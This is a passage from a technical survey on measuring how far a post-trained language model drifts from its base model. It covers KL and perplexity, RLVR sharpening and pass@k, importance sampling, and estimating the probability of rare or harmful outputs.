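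By this measure, the collapsed policy's outputs are closer to the base model than the base model's own outputs are. The gap can be much larger for long responses. If the base model's entropy is 200 nats and a policy always writes one response with a base log-probability of −150, that response scores 50 nats higher than the base model's own outputs do on average. But the policy's KL divergence from the base model is 150 nats, a density ratio of about 10⁶⁵.

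Entropy is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper limit on the KL. The collapsed policy in the table has a score of 4.6 nats, so its KL is at most 4.6 nats. The limit is of little use for long reasoning, since a perplexity of 1.2 over 5,000 tokens allows a KL of more than 900 nats.

Subtracting the post-trained model's average negative log-probability on its own outputs from the base model's average on the same outputs gives the KL divergence. The post-trained model already computes its probabilities when it generates text, so base-model likelihood alone is mainly useful when only the text is available, as with a commercial model that doesn't disclose its probabilities.

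### Perplexity after reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares responses to two problems picked at random from the 2024 AIME. The base model Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with RLVR each generated 16 responses to each problem. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses closely matched the lower part of its perplexity range on its own responses. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses, and that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

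Two problems are a small sample, and a policy that had lost variety would produce the same result. The paper's measurements suggest that variety had fallen. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 per token at a temperature of 0.6. (Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely.) It matched the base model's entropy of about 0.47 only when the temperature was raised to 0.9. If these figures are in nats, the trained model could have a KL from the base model of 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the base model's perplexity on the trained model's text would still be no higher than on its own. This is only a rough illustration, because lowering the temperature changes both distributions.

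Averaging over tokens can also hide a single very unlikely token. One with a probability of one in a million under the base model raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only 1.4%.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, made a similar comparison on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and plotted each response's average log-likelihood per token under the base model. The trained model's responses were heavily concentrated at the highest-likelihood peak, while the base model's were more spread out. This is firmer evidence that reinforcement learning favours text that is already likely under the base model, but it still does not separate the KL from the entropy.

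In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked perplexity during RLVR. The policy's responses became more and more likely under the base model, while the base model's responses, including correct solutions, became less and less likely under the policy.

The second result is easier to interpret because the base model's entropy doesn't change during training. When the base model generates the text and the policy scores it, the average score is H(π₀) + KL(π₀‖π), so apart from the averaging by length, a rise in the score is a rise in KL(π₀‖π). This divergence was therefore growing while the policy's outputs looked increasingly typical of the base.

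Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how the policy learns from its own samples. If a problem has two correct solutions with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01, the policy samples the first about twenty times as often and reinforces it far more. For example, the Qwen2.5-Math models initially solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language, but the code solutions gradually disappeared during training. Code had initially been the more accurate method on the Minerva benchmark, and performance fell on the problems that suited it.

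A model's final answers can become less varied while its average entropy per token rises. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from several models trained with reinforcement learning. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained for an unusually long time, the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, but the average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52. The identity uses the entropy of the full text, so the base model's perplexity on such a model's outputs could rise even as the final answers become more uniform.

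### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, it should be possible to get similar results without any training. Karan and Du tested this by sampling from the base model's distribution raised to a power:

$$p_\alpha(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}$$

An α above 1 shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. They used α = 4, which would turn the base model in the table above into the collapsed policy. The response with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 10⁻⁸, and all the others together get less than 10⁻⁶⁵.

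Lowering the temperature to 1/4 differs from power sampling because it applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose the 0.01 response has its own first token and all the other responses share a different one. Low-temperature sampling weights these two tokens by 0.01⁴ and 0.99⁴, so it produces the 0.01 response about once in a hundred million attempts. Power sampling produces it almost every time, because it applies the power to the probability of the complete response.

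Nobody can sample from the power distribution exactly, since that would require summing over all possible responses. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly revises a draft. It picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities under the base model, corrected for how likely the generator was to propose each. They extend the draft in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted revisions per block. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

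The table gives the percentage of problems that each method solved on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
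| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and low-temperature sampling alone achieved two-thirds. Power sampling's largest advantages over GRPO were on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is an instruction-tuned model, not a base model. GRPO is also a weak baseline there, because it barely improved that model on maths and made it worse at programming.

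These results support the view that much of the accuracy gain comes from sharpening. The trained policy may still be far from the base model, because sharpening can produce a very large density ratio.

### Pass@k and the base model's reach

Likelihoods depend on exact wording, and many different texts can solve the same problem. To ask whether the base model can produce a correct solution at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability s, then

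$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-s)^k$$

In practice, s is unknown. Yue and colleagues draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random subset of k would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 1,024 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.2% and pass@256 is 44%.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

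They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and measured accuracy as training went on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
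| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test fell by about 5 points. But the paper's claim that base models consistently do better is too strong for these runs. After 150 steps, the trained model scored a point higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and models trained with three of the other five algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model on the Omni-MATH test.

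Results on individual problems are similar. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19, all among those 23. In a group of programming problems, the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the model it started from had missed.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

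A behaviour can have a large behaviour-level ratio even if the base model sometimes produces it. If the base model solves a problem twice in 1,024 attempts and the policy solves it 90% of the time, the policy is about 460 times as likely to solve it. The same applies to harmful behaviour, so finding one example in a thousand base-model samples would be no reassurance about a policy that does the same thing routinely.

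The ratio is often much smaller. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems, selected because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed them under greedy decoding but solved them after reinforcement learning. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Its average pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5%, so training can have raised it by a factor of at most 4.3.

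A base model's pass@k also depends on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of worked examples can substantially change base models' reasoning scores. Yue and colleagues included no worked examples in their prompts, so better prompts might have widened the base models' lead.

### When a guess counts as a solution

Most maths benchmarks check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 8,192. Wu and colleagues gave ProRL and its starting model 8,192 attempts at each of the 30 problems from 2024, enough that random guessing could have solved them all. The starting model solved 28 (93.3%) and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%).

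The problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a test set with 30 possible answers, on which the base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) used a scheduling task where the answer is the number of activities that fit, at most 16. The base model soon got this number right nearly 100% of the time. When it also had to list the exact activities, its pass@256 was 0.14, compared with 0.64 after RLVR. On a second task, finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, the trained models still did poorly when the sequence itself was checked.

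To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them for the hardest solvable problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a version of the 2024 AIME without the easily guessed problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

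Checking reasoning by hand is difficult, and one of the two correct base-model solutions printed in the paper contains arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then computes 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73.

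*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checks each solution several times. These checks filtered out many flawed base-model solutions, while scores after RLVR stayed high even when a solution had to pass every check. The result weakens the claim that base models can solve more problems given enough samples, although the checker might be more lenient towards reasoning that resembles its own style.

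RLVR doesn't necessarily fix flawed reasoning either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines problems that models fail to learn during training. Correct answers to these problems came from much poorer reasoning than correct answers to learnable ones, and that reasoning did not improve with training.

### Can longer or different training go further?

The ProRL paper reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models on about 3,400 questions in maths, science, programming and logic, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from another model's reasoning.

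The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside maths. It also failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved 2,388 questions. On a few puzzle types, the first version kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested, so the training seems to have expanded what the model can solve in some areas.

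Many of the other gains were in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Some of the gains and losses will also be due to chance. A model with a one-in-5,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 4,096 attempts about 44% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability that both models assigned to solutions written by stronger models. On olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 under the starting model to 1.28 under ProRL. Over 1,000 tokens, a drop of that size would make the text about 10⁴² times as likely.

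Training on outside material can more clearly extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a much higher solve rate than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

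Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. To address this, they drew 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of those problems, and then applied GRPO. They repeated the process three times.

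Across five starting models, average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This gain from so few examples suggests that the limit in earlier studies came partly from the training method. But the teacher supplied the new solutions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found them.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, SELF, improved the model without a teacher. It trains only on problems the model fails under greedy decoding, and it penalises the model for giving less probability to the base model's responses. On Minerva, it raised the pass@256 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.9% to 71.7%, while GRPO lowered it to 60.7%. *INFUSER* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base trained with its method stayed ahead of the untrained model up to k = 128 on four maths benchmarks, but that the untrained model caught up at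 k = 4 on a general reasoning benchmark.

RLVR therefore often narrows the set of problems a model can solve in a few hundred attempts, but reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Pass@k also can't establish that a behaviour is absent from the base model, because even with no successes in 1,024 samples, the base model's probability of success on each attempt could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

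### Reasoning that is hard to read

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's reasoning harder to follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on a range of tasks and tested whether a verifier could work out the model's answer from its reasoning. On some tasks, the reasoning became too vague to help the verifier. In matrix puzzles, the model stopped working through the steps and often restated parts of the task instead, even as its accuracy improved.

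Base-model likelihood is better suited to detecting unusual language than missing steps. Strange words or broken grammar should raise the perplexity, but missing steps will not necessarily do so. A vague summary in fluent English may have a lower perplexity than a precise calculation in unusual notation.

*JudgeRLVR* (2026) uses perplexity to track changes in style during training. At each step, it samples ten outputs and scores them with the fixed SFT model from which reinforcement learning began. This reference model already produces assistant-style text, so the scores don't measure what SFT changed. A fall in perplexity could also come from less varied outputs rather than a more familiar style. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the trained model's entropy at the same step.

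## Can the largest density ratio be estimated?

A quantilizer-style argument needs an upper limit on the worst-case ratio, or at least on the ratio for every harmful kind of behaviour. The ratio for a single response is much easier to find, because anyone with both models' weights can calculate it exactly, as in the France example. However, *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) notes that the software used to serve a model slightly alters its probabilities, so the policy's score should come from the software and decoding settings that people use.

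The largest density ratio is harder to estimate because there are so many responses to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens. The largest ratio found in any sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and a better search can only raise that bound.

A behaviour-level ratio requires the base model's total probability of the behaviour, which is hard to estimate when it is tiny and spread over many wordings.

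*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example in which all of these quantities can be calculated. It compares 100 tosses of a fair coin with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The fair coin represents the base model, the biased coin represents the policy, and each sequence of tosses represents a 100-token response. Each head multiplies the density ratio by 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.6.

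| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| density ratio of a sequence with 70 heads | about 3,700 |
| KL of the policy from the base model | 8.2 nats |
| behaviour-level ratio for "at least 70 heads" | about 14,000 |
| worst-case ratio (100 heads) | about 4 × 10¹⁴ |

The policy produces 100 heads with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so sampling will not find the worst case. The most extreme of a million policy samples would typically have about 90 heads and a ratio of about 90 billion, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the true maximum. We know that maximum only because the tosses are independent. In a language model, each token's ratio depends on all the text before it, so choosing the token with the largest ratio at every step may not lead to the response with the largest ratio.

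### What it means to see nothing

Suppose that none of m samples shows a certain behaviour. If its probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the sample:

$$(1-p)^m=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

With 95% confidence, the probability is therefore below about 3/m. After 10,000 samples without an occurrence, the limit is 0.03%.

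If a behaviour never occurs in a sample from the base model, the sample gives only an upper limit on the base model's probability of that behaviour. An upper limit on the density ratio requires a lower limit on that probability. For example, if the policy shows a behaviour in 1% of its responses and the base model shows it in none of 10,000, the ratio is probably at least 33, but it could be a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

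The 3/m rule is more useful when applied to the policy's density ratios. Let M now be the largest ratio among m responses sampled from the policy. With 95% confidence, the policy puts at most about 3/m of its probability on responses with larger ratios. For every behaviour B, this gives

$$\pi(B)\le M\,\pi_0(B)+\frac{3}{m}$$

With 3,000 samples, the extra term is 0.1%. This is much weaker than a quantilizer's guarantee, because that 0.1% could consist entirely of disasters.

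### Reweighting samples from another model

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. To estimate the average of a quantity f under the policy, one can draw n responses from the base model and weight each by its density ratio:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}$$

The result is correct on average, but it can be useless unless n is very large. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the number of samples needed is roughly e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the policy from the base model in nats. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats, 485 million at 20 nats and 10⁴³ at 100 nats. So many are needed because the policy's typical responses are about e^KL times less probable under the base model, which therefore seldom produces any of them.

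This threshold assumes that the policy's log-ratios stay close to their average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the full theorem is more precise than the familiar summary because it includes the spread of the log-ratios. Suppose the KL is 20 nats and the sample contains e¹⁰ (about 22,000) base responses. The chance that the sample's average density ratio is at least half its true value is then at most 0.7% plus twice the policy's chance of giving a response with a log-ratio of 15 nats or less.

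Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, also derives minimum sample sizes from several other divergences. Asymmetric divergences such as KL give larger minimums than symmetric ones such as total variation.

Sampling from the policy instead often makes sense for a behaviour-level ratio. If training has made a behaviour common, the policy's samples will contain many examples of it, and weighting each by π₀(y)/π(y) gives an estimate of the base model's probability of that behaviour. In the coin example, the fair coin gives at least 70 heads only about once in 25,000 attempts. A thousand sequences from the fair coin would probably contain no such case, but a thousand weighted sequences from the biased coin would estimate the fair coin's probability to within about 6%. Sampling from the fair coin would take more than six million sequences to reach the same precision.

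Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that, in this situation, the required number of samples depends on the KL of the target distribution, restricted to the event, from the sampling model. Here the target is the base model, and the event is a response that shows the behaviour. In the coin example, that KL is only about 1.4 nats.

The method fails when the two models show the behaviour in different ways. In the earlier example, the base model always declined a request, using a thousand equally likely wordings, and the policy always used one of them. An estimate from the policy's samples would put the base model's probability of declining at 0.1% instead of 100%, and the behaviour-level ratio at 1,000 instead of 1.

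This error overstates the ratio, which is the cautious direction. The estimate can also understate the ratio, but is unlikely to do so by much. The estimate of the base model's probability is never negative and its average is at most the true value, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. Dividing it by 20 gives a lower limit on the base model's probability with 95% confidence, and so an upper limit on the ratio if we know the policy's probability. This works only for a behaviour chosen in advance.

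### Checking that the ratios average one

Density ratios have an average of exactly one over the base model's responses:

$$\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

A sample average far below one means that the sample is missing responses that carry much of the policy's probability. In the coin example, a sequence with equal numbers of heads and tails has a ratio of 0.00016. In a sample of 100 sequences from the fair coin, the most heads in any one sequence would typically be about 62, and the average ratio would be about 0.05. The other 95% of the policy's probability lies on sequences with more heads than any in the sample.

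The variability of the weighted values is a less reliable check. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the estimated standard deviation in the coin example stayed fairly small as the sample grew to a million, which made the estimate look more accurate than it was. When a sample misses all the important responses, the weights it contains are all close to zero, so they vary little.

They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, since the sample is too small if one response accounts for much of the sum. But they also give a counterexample. Suppose the base model picks uniformly from a million responses, while the policy puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 base responses will probably miss the favoured one. Every ratio in the sample is then about 0.5, so the largest weight's share is only 0.1% and the check doesn't detect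 the problem. The average ratio does, because it is about 0.5 rather than 1, which shows that the sample misses half the policy's probability.

The average can't rule out a rare response with an enormous ratio. In the earlier example, where the policy raises one response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, almost any base sample would miss that response and have an average ratio of 0.999. The missed response has only a thousandth of the policy's probability, but its ratio of a billion is the largest.

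### Bounding every behaviour at once

Kulynych and Asoodeh estimate a curve that covers all behaviours, so nobody has to list them. For each base probability α, the curve gives the highest probability that any behaviour with that base probability can have under the policy. Their algorithm draws n base responses and sorts them from highest to lowest density ratio. The top k represent about k/n of the base model's probability. The sum of their ratios divided by n estimates the policy's probability of the same group. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other group with the same base probability can have a higher probability under the policy.

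In the coin example, "at least 70 heads" has a ratio of about 14,000, the largest possible for any behaviour that is equally rare under the fair coin. The largest ratio for a single sequence is much higher, at 4 × 10¹⁴.

Sampling limits how far the curve can go. With 1,000 base responses, its first point is at a base probability of 0.1%, and it can't resolve anything rarer. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that the error is at most proportional to

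$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where B is an upper limit on the density ratio. The theorem therefore assumes that the worst-case ratio has a finite limit, and its error bound is useful only if that limit is small compared with √n. For B = 1,000, an error of one percentage point would take on the order of 10¹⁰ samples. The algorithm also rescales the ratios to average exactly one. This corrects for random noise, but it removes the warning described above, so the average needs checking beforehand.

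The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, run in one software package, as the original model. The alternatives were the same model served with vLLM and two compressed versions of it. The aim was to bound how often each alternative would comply with harmful requests without having to judge the alternative's responses. The bounds were fairly narrow for vLLM, for example within five percentage points of the original rate on one benchmark, but loose for the compressed models. Post-training usually changes a model far more than switching serving engines does, so bounds for a base model and its chat version would probably be looser still.

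### Estimating the ratio from text alone

Outsiders often can't see a model's probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the models whose interfaces did not provide these probabilities. It estimates each next-token probability by sampling repeatedly from the same context and counting how often each token appears.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) does something similar for words. It adds a small constant to every estimate so that words that never occur don't get a probability of zero. At 1,000 queries per word, scoring a 200-word response would take 200,000 queries. Words with probabilities well below one in a thousand would still usually be missing from the samples, and the arbitrary constant would determine their estimated log-ratios.

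Another approach trains a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart. The training data has equal numbers of responses from each model, to prompts drawn from the same distribution. Let c be the probability the classifier gives that a response y came from the policy. Apart from a constant factor, the standard cross-entropy loss from that response is, on average,

$$-\pi(y)\ln c-\pi_0(y)\ln(1-c)$$

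The derivative with respect to c is zero when π(y)/c = π₀(y)/(1 − c), so the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The France response is 19.2 times as likely under the policy, so the ideal classifier would give c = 0.95. If the training data contained ten policy responses for each base response, we would have to divide c/(1 − c) by ten to get the density ratio. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), a physics paper that uses this method, also scales its estimates so that their average over the reference distribution is one.

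The estimate depends on what the classifier can detect. A classifier given only the first word of the France response would estimate a ratio of 3, the ratio for responses starting with "Paris". A classifier that can't detect a subtle security flaw in generated code would average over flawed and sound programs, and could miss a large ratio for the flawed ones.

Classifiers also do badly when the models are easy to tell apart. At a log-ratio of 20 nats, c should differ from 1 by only two parts in a billion. A classifier that gives 0.9999 has almost the same loss but implies a ratio of about 10,000 instead of 485 million. Training data can't correct the error, because a sample of ordinary size contains no base responses of this kind.

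*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), by Rhodes and colleagues, named this problem the "density chasm". In their experiments, classifiers typically worked well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats but were often severely inaccurate when it was larger. In a simple one-dimensional case, error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

Their solution was to place intermediate distributions between the two. A classifier compares each neighbouring pair, and the product of the estimated ratios gives the ratio between the ends. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) writes this as

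$$\frac{p}{q}=\frac{p}{m_1}\times\frac{m_1}{m_2}\times\dots\times\frac{m_K}{q}$$

and proposes an alternative that uses one classifier with many classes.

For text, one could build the intermediates by having the policy write the first 20 tokens and the base model finish the response, then the first 40 tokens, and so on. Each neighbouring pair would differ only in which model wrote one stretch of 20 tokens. At 0.5 nats per token, each step would be about 10 nats, well within the range where classifiers worked. But the errors multiply, so if each of ten estimated ratios is 20% too low, their product is about nine times too low.

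Recent work on language models uses classifier-based ratios for other purposes:

- *E-valuator* (2025) uses them to monitor AI agents. Simple logistic regression on a few hundred calibration examples was enough to control the rate of false alarms.
- *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a network to distinguish a student model's samples from its teacher's, and uses the estimated ratio as a reward for the student.
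- *TokenRatio* (2026) applies ratio matching to preference training, and describes logistic classification as the predominant way to estimate such ratios.

In these applications, a ratio can be useful if it gives a good training signal or separates two groups, even if the most extreme values are inaccurate.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare output directly. Doing this for both models would give a behaviour-level ratio.

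Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer's top prediction would be a particular token. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random strings of tokens drawn from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton measured token probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

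Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely and then reweighting them. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. The more sophisticated of these split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,000 observations into more than four billion artificial ones.

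Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. The simpler extrapolation barely beat guessing a constant. However, many estimates were exactly zero, which the main accuracy measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the known answers, which wouldn't be available in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark with a measure that allows estimates of zero. They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸.

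Their estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the recombination method, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But they were more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. The recombination method scored better when the measure penalised underestimates heavily.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimating a probability may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic risks. But for the base model's probability in a density ratio, underestimating is preferable, because that probability is the denominator and overestimating it makes the policy look closer to the base model than it is.

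*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how a distribution of inputs passes through a network instead of sampling. This method beat random sampling, but on simple networks with random weights rather than on trained language models.

#### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for the most dangerous query in a large set. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores in a small test set. They plotted these against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, fitted a straight line, and extended it to larger sets.

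They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with two Claude models and their base models. In most of these tests, the behaviour was a single fixed sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. Some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten, since the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude.

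If the forecasts for a policy and its base model were each wrong by a factor of ten, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100. Extending a line through the largest density ratios in a sample would be riskier still, because if training had raised the probability of one response far more than any other, the rest of the sample might not predict that response's ratio.

#### Estimating harmful responses to a given request

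Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating what is needed for a behaviour-level ratio. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they estimate the probability that a model's complete response to a given request is harmful. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five instruction-tuned models, and used another model to judge the responses.

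| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To reduce the number of samples needed, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They kept this version fairly close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by having the original generate the rest of the response after the first part. They then sampled from the unsafe version and reweighted each response by its density ratio. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

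Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. The comparison with ordinary sampling doesn't show how accurate such small estimates are, because it left out every request for which 10,000 samples produced no harmful response.

The probability also varied greatly with the wording of the request. When another model rephrased one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, without trying to bypass safeguards, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19%. A behaviour-level ratio measured on one prompt may therefore poorly predict the ratio on close paraphrases.

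The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't write out long reasoning. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Dorman and colleagues, instead uses a Markov chain to sample responses that a judge scores as extreme. Its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories.

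Judge errors are a particular problem for density ratios. Suppose the base model's true probability of a harmful response is one in a million, but the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses. The base model's rate then appears to be about one in 10,000. If the policy's rate is 1%, the estimated ratio is about 100, while the true ratio is 10,000. More samples would not fix this, so the judge's false-positive rate has to be well below the base model's true rate.

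## How much can a rare bad outcome grow under a given divergence?

If the density ratio of policy to base never exceeds M, a behaviour with probability b under the base model has probability at most Mb under the policy. Most published distances are KL values, however, and the worst-case ratios behind them are unknown. A KL value also limits how common a rare behaviour can become, but far more loosely.

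### The limit that KL implies

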